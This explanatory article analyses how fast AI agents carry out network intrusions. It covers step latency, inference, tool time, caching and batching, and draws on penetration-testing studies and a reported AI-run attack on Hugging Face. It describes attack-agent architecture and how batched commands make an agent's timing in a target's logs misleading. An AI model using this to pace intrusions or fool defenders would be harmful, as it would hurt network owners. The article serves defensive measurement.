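# Step latency and total elapsed time in AI-run intrusions

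## Steps, clocks and the stages of an intrusion

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Two quantities describe how fast such an agent breaks into a computer network. Step latency is the time from the start of one step to the start of the next. In each step, the model makes one decision, the software runs the resulting commands, and the results return to the model. Elapsed time is the wall-clock time between two events in the intrusion, such as the first contact with the target and the theft of data. Step latency is commonly a few seconds, while elapsed time may be minutes, hours or days.

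An agent can issue a command every few seconds and still need many hours to make progress. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, took 1.5 to 3 seconds per decision, or 20 to 40 decisions a minute. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. These response times come from one set-up rather than a controlled benchmark, and they exclude the time the commands took. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), some sessions on a cyber range, a practice network for attack and defence, ran past eight hours. At 20 decisions a minute, eight hours would allow 9,600 decisions if only the model took any time. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, left more than 17,000 recorded events, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure*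 (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that most of the agent's actions failed.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for OpenAI's coding agent, and attack agents run on the same principle. The software around the model builds a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then processes the prompt and generates a reply, a step called inference. The reply contains either a final answer or a tool call, such as a shell command. If it contains a tool call, the software runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle ends when a reply contains no tool call, and Bolin notes that hundreds of tool calls may come before that.

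Attack agents often also have a component that checks whether an attempt worked. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026) examines a system in which the model plans, an executor runs the commands and collects their output and error messages, and a validator checks these against a success criterion. The system then continues, retries, submits an answer or halts. Retries also take time. The model also extracts what it learned from each result and adds it to a knowledge store, which takes model time but sends nothing to the target.

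The definition of a step varies between sources. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) counts every model call as a step, so a system that makes one call to choose a command and another to file the result takes two steps to send a single command, while a leaner system takes one. Cyber ranges use the word differently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network in 32 "steps", and reports results on it in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Those steps are milestones in the attack, and an agent may go through the loop many times to reach one.

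The definitions below keep the quantities apart.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Step | One pass of the agent loop: a model call, the tool actions it orders, and the return of their results |
| Action | One command or request to a system; a single step may send several |
| Step latency | Time from the start of one step to the start of the next |
| Inference delay | The part of step latency that goes on waiting for the model's output |
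| Tool time | The part of step latency that goes on running a command and waiting for the target or network to answer |
| Orchestration overhead | Time the surrounding software takes to build prompts, start environments, schedule agents and pass results |
| Elapsed time | Wall-clock time between two named events |
| Agent time | The running times of all agents added together |
| Critical path | The longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before it |
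| Action rate | Actions per unit of time, over all agents together |
| Breakout time | Time from an intruder's first access to its move to another system |
| Attack tempo | How fast an attack moves towards its goal compared with how fast defenders can respond |

### The stages of an intrusion

Defenders usually divide an intrusion by what the intruder is trying to achieve. Their common vocabulary comes from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit. The version dated 28 April 2026 in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 aims, or "tactics", for company networks. Five broader stages are enough for discussing timing.

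The intruder starts with reconnaissance, finding out which machines, services and people the target has. It then gains first access through a working login or a flaw that lets it run a command. The account it gets this way is often an ordinary user's, so the next stage is gaining privileges. CISA's *Credential Access (TA0006)*, a page by the US government's cybersecurity agency, explains that intruders can often enter and explore a network without special rights but need higher permissions, such as a local administrator's, to achieve their goals. The intruder then moves to other systems, a stage called lateral movement. To reach its goal, it may copy data out of the network, or alter, interrupt or destroy what is there.

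Real intrusions repeat these stages or take them out of order. An intruder that reaches a second machine may have to look around again and may again lack the rights it needs. Different models also take different routes. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran four models 100 times each against one deliberately vulnerable server with three services. GPT-4o-mini targeted the file-transfer service first in 82% of its runs and a Qwen model in 63%, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite began with the web service.

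The stages matter for measurement because each move from one to the next is an event that can be timed. A step count doesn't record these moves. A thousand steps may take an intruder deep into a network, or they may all be reconnaissance.

### From steps to elapsed time

A single agent works mostly in series, since the model cannot react to a result that has not arrived. Bai, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *SPORK*, break the loop down accordingly: the model reads the new text, generates its reasoning and a tool call, and stands idle until the tool returns. They found that only 15 to 25% of tool calls in two benchmarks, one of general questions and one of programming, could have run alongside the call before. (Attack work may divide differently; scanning many machines, for instance, splits up easily.) Steps that must wait for one another form the critical path, and elapsed time is the sum along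 it:

**Elapsed time = Σ (inference delay + tool time + orchestration overhead) + waits between steps**

The sum Σ covers the steps on the critical path between the start event and the stop event. Waits are periods when no step is running, for example while the software pauses because a model provider has rejected a request, or while a person decides whether to approve the next command.

In a hypothetical three-step intrusion, the agent scans a network, reads a file on one machine, and logs in to a second. After the second step, the model's provider refuses a request because the agent has used up its allowance for that minute, so the software waits 30 seconds before trying again.

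| Step | Inference delay | Tool time | Orchestration overhead | Wait before next step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scan the network | 3 | 45 | 1 | 0 | 49 |
| 2. Read a file | 4 | 2 | 1 | 30 | 37 |
| 3. Log in to a second machine | 5 | 12 | 1 | – | 18 |
| **Sum** | **12** | **59** | **3** | **30** | **104** |

The elapsed time from the start of the scan to the login is 104 seconds. Step latency is measured from the start of one step to the start of the next, so step 2 has a latency of 37 seconds, including the wait, although its own work took 7. Step 3 has no successor, so its latency ends when its result returns. Timing only the model's replies would give an average of 4 seconds and a total of 12, less than an eighth of the elapsed time.

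If a second agent works for 60 seconds alongside the first and finds nothing useful, agent time rises to 164 seconds while elapsed time stays at 104. If instead the second agent took 90 seconds and step 3 needed its result, step 3 would begin at second 90 rather than at second 86 as in the table. The critical path would then run through the second agent, and the login would come at second 108.

Measuring the terms of the identity from real logs takes some care. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* uses time stamps to count the time before each model response as generation and the time before each tool result as tool time, so orchestration overhead is counted in one or the other unless the log marks it separately. This overhead can be large. For agents on software tasks, *AgentCgroup* (2026) attributes 31 to 48% of the full task time to starting containers and agents, 13 to 24% to tools and 40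 to 45% to the model.

Overlapping parts of a step can cause the opposite error, counting the same seconds twice. Bai and colleagues' system, for example, guesses the model's next tool call and starts the tool while the model is still reasoning. Some seconds then belong to both inference delay and tool time, and should be added to the total only once.

### Where the clock starts and stops

An elapsed time is meaningful only when its start and end events are both specified. The literature is imprecise about this. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) lists papers that report response time, latency, mean time to respond or remediate, exploit time, report-generation time and the speed of discovering assets. Several of these measures would have different values for the same run.

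Three start events are usual:

- **Task given.** The operator hands the agent its instructions. The clock then includes planning and set-up, which a defender cannot see.
- **First contact.** The agent's first request reaches the target. A defender can find this moment afterwards if the logs go back far enough and the request stands out from the ordinary background of scans.
- **First access.** The agent first logs in to one of the target's systems or runs a command on it. All the reconnaissance before that moment drops out.

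And there are four usual stops:

- **First flag.** A flag is a piece of text that the designers of a test hide in a system, so that retrieving it proves the attack worked. Real networks have none.
- **Administrator rights.** It matters whether these are rights over one machine or over the whole network.
- **Second system.** With first access as the start, this gives breakout time.
- **Data taken.** The first byte to leave and the last may be hours apart.

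Erdem's experiment shows how much the measured time can depend on when the clock stops. In runs with at least one successful exploit, the first came on the fourth to sixth pass of the loop, roughly 15 to 30 seconds in. But GPT-4o-mini's 100 runs took about 21 hours to collect, or about twelve and a half minutes per run, including a 15-second pause between runs. A headline about this model could give either figure, although the second is about 25 to 50 times the first.

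The shorter figure also needs qualifying, because the "first exploit" was a different task for models that began with the file-transfer service than for those that began with the web service. The prompt also named the tools and the order of the phases, and in 398 of the 400 runs one scanning tool could reuse results stored in an earlier run. Erdem estimates that this reuse took 5 to 30 seconds off the fourth pass. Without the stored results, a run that first succeeded on that pass might have taken twice as long to do so.

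Changing the start event has a similar effect. Hugging Face's technical timeline of the July 2026 attack dates the recovered actions from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, a span of nearly four and a half days, but says the intruder spent roughly two and a half days inside the company's own infrastructure. Both figures can be right because they start from different events. Dividing the longer span by the roughly 17,600 recovered actions gives an average of one action about every 22 seconds, but the actions came from many short-lived environments, so this rate does not show the latency of any single step.

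According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute's cyber ranges begin with the intruder already inside the network. The reconnaissance at the start of The Last Ones therefore takes place inside the network, and a time for the whole range would not include the work of getting in.

### Human task time

AISI estimates that The Last Ones, a range, would take humans 20 hours, and it reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. The 20-hour figure describes the range's difficulty, not the model's running time.

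"Time horizons" work the same way. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, defines them in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR first determines how long each task takes a human expert, for most tasks by paying skilled people to attempt it and averaging the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is one half. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't indicate that the agent tends to run for two hours.

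METR also distinguishes long tasks from large amounts of work. It counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could work on them in parallel. In this respect, human task time is closer to the length of a critical path than to total labour. However, it reflects the path a person would take, and an agent may find a shorter one.

The human times are uncertain. AISI timed experts on a little over a third of the tasks in its narrower cyber suite and used expert estimates for the rest, and it has few human timings for the six longest tasks. A time horizon also depends on the test conditions. In AISI's example, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a fixed limit on text per task, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks like those in the suite that take human experts 16 minutes.

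A rule of thumb for converting human time into agent time would be unreliable. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, but gives no exact times because these vary greatly with the company serving the model and with the set-up. It attributes much of the advantage to agents taking fewer actions, for example writing a program in one go where a person would write and revise. That saving in steps may not carry over to an intrusion in which most attempts fail. AISI plots progress on The Last Ones against tokens, the small units of text a model reads and writes, with a budget of 100 million per attempt. Converting tokens into hours would require the model's speed, tool time, overhead and waits, which a token count does not include.

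## What makes up the delay in a single step

The most detailed public timings of the parts of a step come from coding agents rather than attack agents. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) presents logs of about 4,300 sessions, comprising about 357,000 steps, in which 43 developers used OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Because the logs record programming work, they are a better guide to how each part of a step behaves than to how long an attacker's step lasts.

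### Inference delay

A request to a hosted model goes through several delays before any output appears. It crosses the network to the provider, whose servers check it and convert its text into tokens. It may then wait for a free processor to run the model. Yu and Nathan (2026) report in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* that OpenAI's checking and routing became a noticeable part of the delay once the model ran fast enough.

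The model's own work has two phases, which *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) calls prefill and decode. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and computes intermediate results, called keys and values, that it uses during decode. In decode, or generation, it produces the reply one token at a time, each depending on those before it. Prefill is much faster per token because the processors can work on many input tokens at once.

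Time to first token is the time from sending the request to receiving the first piece of the reply. It therefore includes the network, the provider's checks, any queue and prefill. The rest of the delay depends on the length of the reply and the speed of generation. Ismayilov (2026), in *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing*, models an agent's inference in this way:

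**Inference delay = time to first token + output tokens / tokens per second**

For Codex, Zhu and colleagues estimate a time to first token of 3.1 seconds and a median generation speed of 61.3 tokens per second. The table applies these values to the median, 90th-percentile and 99th-percentile Codex reply lengths from the same logs. Replies range from little more than a tool call to long reasoning traces that can run to thousands of tokens.

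| Reply | Output tokens | Time to first token (s) | Generation (s) | Inference delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (median) | 184 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Longer (90th percentile) | 939 | 3.1 | 15.3 | 18.4 |
| Long reasoning trace (99th percentile) | 3,508 | 3.1 | 57.2 | 60.3 |

Half of the short reply's delay passes before the first token arrives, compared with about 5% of the long trace's delay. A provider's advertised tokens per second is therefore a poor guide to the delay of a short tool call. The 184-token reply takes 6.1 seconds, an effective speed of 30 tokens per second, which is half the generation speed. Zhu and colleagues measured effective speed directly and found a median of 33.9 tokens per second for Codex, so the formula is a reasonable approximation, though individual steps vary widely around it.

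Many services hide the model's reasoning from the user, which complicates the measurement. Hidden tokens still take time to generate, so they belong in the formula's token count. But if the "time to first token" is measured to the first *visible* word, it already includes the reasoning, and adding the reasoning tokens would count them twice. Zhu and colleagues dealt with this by taking the time from the input to the end of the reasoning and subtracting the time the reasoning tokens would have needed at the measured speed.

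### Growing context and prompt caching

The prompt grows with nearly every step. In the median step of the TraceLab logs, the model received about 119,000 tokens of history and 875 new tokens, and wrote 214. The output of a large network scan would stay in the prompt for every later step unless the software shortened or removed it.

Later steps tend to be slower as a result. Among the Codex steps, median generation speed fell from about 74 tokens per second at 12,000 tokens of context to about 55 near 185,000, and the estimated time to first token rose from about 1.5 to 2.9 seconds. At these values, a 184-token reply takes 4.0 seconds early in a session and 6.2 seconds late in it. Claude's effective speed held steady at most context lengths and dropped only at the longest. Zhu and colleagues caution that context length alone does not explain the spread, and that the provider's scheduling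 and the model version probably contribute too.

The slowdown would be worse if the model had to reprocess the whole history each time. Prompt caching avoids this by storing the keys and values from an earlier prefill and reusing them when a new prompt begins with the same text. The match must be exact from the first token, so changing a time stamp in the first line prevents reuse of everything after it, while changing one at the end adds almost no delay. Caching also requires a minimum prompt length, between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens for the models Lumer and colleagues tested.

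Lumer and colleagues measured the effect of caching on agents that answered research questions by searching the web, running 40 sessions for each combination of model and caching method. The best method for each model cut time to first token by 6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 13% for GPT-5.2, 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 31% for GPT-4o. Caching saved more time on longer prompts. With a 50,000-token prompt, GPT-4o's time to first token fell from 4,290 to 1,699 milliseconds. However, caching the full conversation instead of only the fixed instructions made GPT-4o about 9% slower than no caching at all. Lumer and colleagues suggest that the provider spent time storing tool results that it never reused.

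Cached values also expire after five minutes to 24 hours, depending on the provider, so a long wait in one step can slow down the next. *TokTier* (2026), a paper on faster conversion of text into tokens, calculated from the TraceLab data that the cache supplied on average 96% of the prompt when less than a minute had passed since the previous step. The share fell to 70% after 5 to 15 minutes and to 17% after more than an hour. For a prompt of 120,000 tokens, the model would have to process about 5,000 tokens after the shortest waits and about 100,000 after the longest. An agent that sits idle during a two-hour scan would probably have to process most of its prompt again when the scan ends.

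Software can also shorten the history by replacing it with a summary, which Zhu and colleagues call compaction. Compaction happened at least once in about 10% of the sessions. The shorter prompt is quicker to process in later steps, but the summary doesn't match the cached prefix, so the first step after a compaction loses much of the cache's benefit.

Even when the model's values are cached, some work is repeated. Yu and Nathan explain that OpenAI's servers used to revalidate and reconvert the entire conversation on every request. OpenAI now offers a connection that stays open between steps and lets the agent's software send only the new material. OpenAI's documentation page *WebSocket Mode* reports a gain of up to roughly 40% for runs with 20 or more tool calls. This is the vendor's own figure and probably reflects favourable cases.

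### Tool time

Tool time can include the command's own computation, the network round trip, and the time the target takes to respond. Reading a file on the agent's own machine involves only the first. A login attempt on a remote server needs little computation, so the network and the server account for most of its time.

Many commands send more than one request. If the requests run one after another, their times add up, so Ismayilov computes tool latency as the time per call multiplied by the number of calls. Suppose a scanner sends 1,000 requests, each of which spends 40 milliseconds on the network and 10 at the target. They take 50 seconds in sequence, or about one second if 50 run at a time and the target can keep up. The agent's log would show only the total in either case. An investigator would need time stamps from the target or from equipment on the network path to separate network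 time from the target's response time.

Most tool calls are short. The project's website, SyFI TraceLab, covers a later and larger collection of 665,453 steps. In that collection, Claude Code's tool for reading a file takes a median of 27 milliseconds and its tool for running shell commands takes a median of 329 milliseconds, although some shell commands run for minutes. Calls of less than a second make up 61.3% of all calls but only 0.6% of total tool time, while calls of more than a minute make up 3.4% of calls and 83.6% of the time. Because of these long calls, the mean tool time per step is 16.7 seconds, far above the median of 0.1 seconds, according to the site's timing tables.

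Tools that depend on outside servers show the same pattern. On a web-browsing benchmark, Bai and colleagues found that the median tool call took 1.19 seconds, but the slowest 5% took at least 70 seconds. They argue that network round trips, container startup and database access impose a minimum wait that faster models cannot reduce.

An intrusion can include several actions that last minutes or hours. The examples below are hypothetical and use round numbers.

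| Action | What sets its length | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Large scan | Number of addresses and the response time of each | 10,000 addresses at 0.1 seconds each, one at a time: 17 minutes |
| Password guessing against a live login | How many attempts the target accepts | 10,000 guesses at one per second: 2.8 hours |
| Compilation | Size of the program and speed of the processor | 300 source files at 2 seconds each: 10 minutes |
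| Bulk transfer | Volume of data and speed of the connection | 100 gigabytes at 100 megabits per second: 2.2 hours |

An intruder who has copied a system's scrambled passwords can also guess them offline. The speed of guessing then depends on the intruder's hardware and no longer on the target's response time.

#### Timeouts and rate limits

A timeout limits how long software waits for an answer. It can apply to a whole command or to a single request within it. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark for AI penetration testing, gave one scanner 600 seconds for its whole run and 8 seconds for each request, with one retry. If the retry has the same limit, an unanswered request can take 16 seconds, far longer than one that is refused immediately. Unused addresses can therefore slow a scan more than active machines do.

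Timeouts also distort the recorded times. In his experiment with 400 runs against a vulnerable server, Erdem stopped any command still running after 300 seconds. Attempts to extract a full database often reached that limit, and they accounted for the largest share of the time the runs spent outside inference. In those cases, the recorded 300 seconds is only the test software's limit, and the log can't be used to determine how much longer the extraction would have taken.

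A rate limit caps the number of requests a system accepts in a set period. If a server accepts 60 requests a minute from one address, 600 requests take about ten minutes, however fast the agent can send them. Some login services lock an account after several wrong passwords, which can stop the guessing altogether. The target's limits add to tool time, while a pause caused by the model provider's rate limit counts as a wait between steps.

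#### Long commands in the background

An agent can do other work while a long command runs. Codex moves such commands into the background and has a separate tool for checking on them or sending them input. Zhu and colleagues link this tool to a large group of replies of around 40 tokens, in which the model does little except continue waiting. These calls lasted 21 seconds on average in the later data. If each check also took about four seconds of inference, a ten-minute scan would appear in the agent's log as about two dozen steps, even though the agent had launched only one command. A count of steps would therefore overstate how much the agent did, and a list of step latencies would not show that one action took ten minutes.

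### Orchestration overhead

Before each model call, the surrounding software must assemble the prompt. Guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, lists gathering context, constructing the prompt and retrieving stored information as delays before inference. These delays are usually small when the software only appends the latest result, and larger when it has to search a store of earlier findings.

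Commands often run in a container, an isolated environment that the software has to create and start. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that originally set up a container for every session before the model could begin, even if the session never used it. After Anthropic changed the design so that the model requests a container only when it needs one, the median time to first token fell by roughly 60% and the 95th percentile by more than 90%. Anthropic measured this time from when the service accepted the work, so it included container start-up. Lumer and colleagues measured from when the request went to the model, so their "time to first token" excludes any set-up before that point.

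In systems with a planning agent and several worker agents, handovers add delay. The planner has to write instructions, the software has to start a worker, and the worker's model has to process a new prompt before it can act. When the worker finishes, the planner has to process its report. All of this may appear in the planner's log as one long tool call. For example, Claude Code's tool for launching another agent can take minutes, and much of that time is the second agent's inference. Adding up tool time from the planner's log alone therefore counts the workers' model time as tool time.

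Logging adds delay only if the next step has to wait for it. Anthropic's service writes every event to a record outside the agent's software, so a crashed run can resume from the last event. A system can often do such bookkeeping in parallel with other work. OpenAI, for instance, now handles billing for one request while starting on the next.

#### The gap between a call and its command

TraceLab offers a rare measurement of overhead around tool calls. Codex logs contain two times for most calls. The end-to-end time runs from the moment the model issues the call to the moment the software records the output. The internal time is how long the command itself ran, as reported by the program that executed it. Over about 338,000 calls with both times, SyFI TraceLab gives totals of 598.6 hours end to end and 470.1 hours internally. The site puts the excess at 129.7 hours, or 21.7% of end-to-end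 time. (This is slightly more than the difference between the totals because the calculation ignores calls whose internal time was the longer of the two.)

The median gap was 0.16 seconds, but 1% of calls had gaps of 10.2 seconds or more. Calls that launched shell commands accounted for 108.7 of the 129.7 hours. For those calls, about two thirds of the end-to-end time passed when the command itself was not running.

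The logs do not show what filled the gap. It may include starting the shell, scheduling, returning the output and waiting for a person to approve the command. Zhu and colleagues suspect that approvals explain many of the longest gaps. An unsupervised attack agent would not wait for approvals, so the 21.7% should not be applied to intrusions. The figure is also not a total for orchestration overhead, because it excludes whatever happens before the model issues the call, such as assembling the prompt.

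An unnoticed fault can also add overhead. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Code sent every shell command to a second, smaller model for a safety check. The testers' software had no route for requests to that model, so each command took about 120 seconds longer, although the command itself ran in a few milliseconds. The testers found the cause only when they compared the run times with the record of model traffic, and correcting the configuration almost eliminated the delay. Without that record, they might have blamed the main model or the tools.

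### Several commands from one reply

So far, each model reply has led to one command. A reply can also contain a script, a short program that runs many commands in order, repeats them for a list of machines or chooses between them by simple rules. This is known as batching. The software runs the script without returning to the model after each command.

According to Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025), each ordinary tool call needs a full pass through the model, which takes from hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds. Batching 20 calls into one block of code eliminates 19 of those passes. The script can also filter the results so that only a summary enters the prompt, which slows the growth of the context. In Anthropic's tests on complex research tasks, average token use fell by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297.

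A hypothetical agent with the Codex speeds given earlier has to run 20 commands that take half a second each. If it issues them one at a time, in 184-token replies, each step takes 6.6 seconds and all 20 take 132 seconds. If it instead writes a 600-token script that runs all 20, inference takes 12.9 seconds and the commands take 10, so the total is 22.9 seconds. Neither total includes orchestration overhead.

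The two runs would look different in the target's logs. In the first, commands arrive 6.6 seconds apart. In the second, the target receives nothing for about 13 seconds and then a command every half second. The half-second gaps include no inference, so a defender who mistook them for the model's latency would conclude that the model was about 13 times as fast in the second run, even though both runs use the same model at the same speed.

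An agent can batch commands only when it can write the later ones before seeing the results of the earlier ones. A script can run the same check on 50 machines, but an unexpected error message may need the model's judgement. Anthropic advises against batching where the model should reason about every intermediate result. Steps in the TraceLab logs averaged only 1.2 tool calls, but this figure understates batching because a shell call that runs a script with dozens of commands counts as one call. To find the step latency behind a series of commands, an investigator has to know which of them came from the same reply. This information is in the agent's own log but usually not in the target's.

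## How much of a run is model time, and what faster inference saves

A faster model shortens only the part of a run spent on inference. In studies that timed agents, that part ranged from under 5% to 98% of the run. Most of the agents were writing software, searching the web or operating a desktop computer. Two of the studies timed penetration tests, but neither covered a real intrusion.

### Penetration tests

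The most direct evidence comes from Erdem's 400 runs against one vulnerable server. The median share of run time spent on inference was between 4.5% and 31.1%, depending on the model, and tools took most of the rest. The experiment's design probably kept the share low. Each reply needed only some reasoning, one command and a label for the current phase, while each command could run for up to 300 seconds. For the three hosted models, the software also kept prompts short by cutting the conversation back to about the last five exchanges.

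With a slower model, inference can take up most of a run. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) describes a prototype that attacked a simulated corporate network in six two-hour runs. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, chose the tasks, and the faster GPT-4o wrote the commands. The planner's two kinds of call took 33 and 56 seconds on average, and a run had about 45 rounds of planning. If each round included one call of each kind, planning took about 67 minutes, or 56% of the run. This estimate from averages leaves out GPT-4o's roughly 200 calls per run, so the full inference share would be higher.

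The difference between the two experiments comes at least partly from their design. The prototype consulted a slow model every two to three minutes, while Erdem's agents used mostly small, quick models and then waited for long commands. An intruder's software could follow either pattern.

### Agents on other tasks

In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found that inference took 71 to 98% of run time. They ran Claude Code with two open models, Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B, on their own server and timed every model request and tool call. The five benchmarks covered data analysis, general questions, programming and command-line work. Inference share was highest on one of the data-analysis benchmarks, at 96 to 98%, and lowest on GAIA, a set of general questions that often require web searches.

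Model time dominated even more clearly in graphical desktop work. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2026) timed two agents on 39 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which an agent reads screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. Agent S2 called GPT-4.1 to plan each step and again to reflect on the result. These calls took 76 to 96% of task time, depending on the application, while screenshots and the actions themselves took about 3% on average. GTA1 used OpenAI's o3 to propose several actions at once and then judge which was best. On one task, setting up a restricted user account, Agent S2 needed 50 steps and more than 40 minutes. GTA1 needed 54 steps and almost twice as long, mainly because of the extra planning and judging.

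Tools took a much larger share of the time in other studies. In *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems*, Park, Kondrashov and colleagues (2026) ran three agent programs on 20 tasks from each of three benchmarks, five times per task, using a Qwen model on a single processor. Tools took 13 to 48% of the time, and the agent software took up to 9%. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, where each run had a fixed time budget, tools took more than half the time with every model.

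*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures ten applications with the same tools. In five of them, components other than the language model took about as much time as the model, or more. In a desktop agent, the simulated desktop took over 70% of the run time. In a system that does machine-learning research, the experiments took 90%.

The table compares these results with those for the programming agents in *AgentCgroup* and the tool-using agents that Bai and colleagues timed. A dash means the study gives no separate figure.

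| Study | Tasks | Inference | Tools | Other overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdem | Penetration tests of one server | 4.5–31.1% | Most of the rest | – |
| Chang and colleagues, desktop agent | Desktop work | Under 30% | Over 70% | – |
| *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* | Tasks with a fixed time budget | 27–46% | 54–73% | – |
| *AgentCgroup* | Programming | 40–45% | 13–24% | Start-up, 31–48% |
| Park and colleagues | Programming, command line, research | – | 13–48% | Agent software, up to 9% |
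| Bai and colleagues | Web research, database lookups | – | 16–37% | – |
| Yuan and colleagues | Data analysis, questions, programming, command line | 71–98% | 2–29% | – |
| Abhyankar and colleagues, Agent S2 | Desktop work | 76–96% | About 3% | – |

### Why the measurements disagree

The studies disagree partly because their agents did different work. An agent that fetches web pages or runs experiments waits much longer for its tools than one that reads small local files, which hardly waits at all. But results also differ on the same benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. Yuan and colleagues found that tools took up to 17.6% of the time, while Park and colleagues found up to 48%.

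Model speed could explain much of that gap. With faster inference, the same tool time takes up a larger share of the run. For example, 30 seconds of tool time is 17.6% of a run with 140 seconds of inference and 48% of a run with 32.5 seconds. Park and colleagues used a model that activates only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, so it probably generated text faster than the models in the other study. The agent software and task selection also differed, and neither study isolates the cause.

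The two results for desktop agents are even further apart, although both come from OSWorld tasks. Agent S2 made two calls to a large model at each step, while Chang and colleagues ran a simpler loop with a different model, Kimi-K2.6. Their simulated desktop also had to capture and send a high-resolution screenshot at every step. They argue that the same application can appear limited by its model or by its tools, depending on whether the model or the simulated environment is slow. In an intrusion, the environment includes the target's network, and the attacker does not control how quickly it responds.

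Inference can also slow down when more agents share the model's server. When Yuan and colleagues raised the number of agents from 15 to 25, generation speed for each request fell from about 30 tokens per second to about 10. The server no longer had enough memory to cache every agent's earlier text. If inference takes 80% of a run and then becomes three times as slow, its share rises to 92%, even though the agent does the same work.

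#### What counts as overhead

The model's share of a run can change considerably depending on when a study starts timing. *AgentCgroup* covers 144 programming tasks, 33 run with Claude Haiku 4.5 over the internet and 111 with GLM-4.7-Flash on a local processor. The model took 40 to 45% of the whole task time, including start-up. Without start-up, tools took an average of 19.8% of the time in the same runs with Haiku and 34.9% with GLM, which leaves about 80% and 65% for the model.

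Most of the start-up time went on preparing large container images, which the software did once per task, so start-up takes up a smaller share of longer tasks. Three minutes of start-up would be half of a six-minute task but less than 1% of an eight-hour intrusion. For a long attack that keeps using the same containers, the shares that exclude start-up are probably the better guide.

Yuan and colleagues count the whole run of an agent launched by the main agent as tool time. On GAIA, these calls averaged 916 seconds with Qwen in its reasoning mode. Much of that time may have been inference, so the model's true share of those runs could be higher than reported.

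#### What the software timed

Some reported time shares reflect gaps in measurement. Kushwaha, Vardhan and colleagues (*DynAMO*, 2026) tested a system of agents for industrial maintenance and at first reported zero tool time, because their software did not time calls to external tools. After reviewers objected, they repeated the analysis with a delay of 0.8 to 2.5 seconds per call, based on ranges observed for retrieving sensor data and records. Tools then took 9% of the time, and inference and orchestration took the other 91%.

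The corrected figure still depends on the chosen delays. If each call had taken ten times as long, the tools' share would have been about 50%. Bai and colleagues' 16% for a benchmark of database lookups has a similar weakness, because it includes a simulated delay of at least two seconds per call. Their 19% for GAIA and 37% for BrowseComp, a web-browsing benchmark, come from real web tools.

#### Rare slow calls

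Because tool times have a long tail, a few slow calls can strongly affect how a run's time divides between model and tools. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls with BrowseComp's tool times, 95 at the median of 1.19 seconds and five at the 95th percentile of 70 seconds. The five slow calls would take 350 of the 463 seconds of tool time. If all 100 calls took the median time, they would take 119 seconds in total. If the run also included 300 seconds of inference, tools would take 61% of the time with the slow calls and 28% if every call took the median time.

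The average split between model and tool time can describe a single run poorly. In *AgentCgroup*, tools took between 0% and 86% of the active time on individual tasks. The tool share may vary at least as widely across intrusions, depending on how much time each spends on long scans and data transfers.

### Amdahl's law

The effect of faster inference on a whole run follows from Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. Let *f* be the share of the original run spent on inference, and let *s* be the factor by which inference becomes faster. If the original run takes one unit of time, inference shrinks from *f* to *f* / *s*, while the remaining 1 − *f* stays the same. The original time divided by the new time gives the speed-up:

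**Speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)**

If inference takes up 60% of a run, a model ten times as fast makes the whole run about 2.2 times as fast, or 1 / (0.4 + 0.06). Even if inference took no time, the other 40% would remain, so the run could be at most 2.5 times as fast.

The next table applies the formula to shares from the studies above and to the 60% example.

| Inference share | Inference 2 times as fast | Inference 10 times as fast | Upper limit |
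|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% (lowest in Erdem) | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| 31.1% (highest in Erdem) | 1.18 | 1.39 | 1.45 |
| 45% (highest in *AgentCgroup*) | 1.29 | 1.68 | 1.82 |
| 60% (example) | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 71% (lowest in Yuan and colleagues) | 1.55 | 2.77 | 3.45 |
| 98% (highest in Yuan and colleagues) | 1.96 | 8.47 | 50 |

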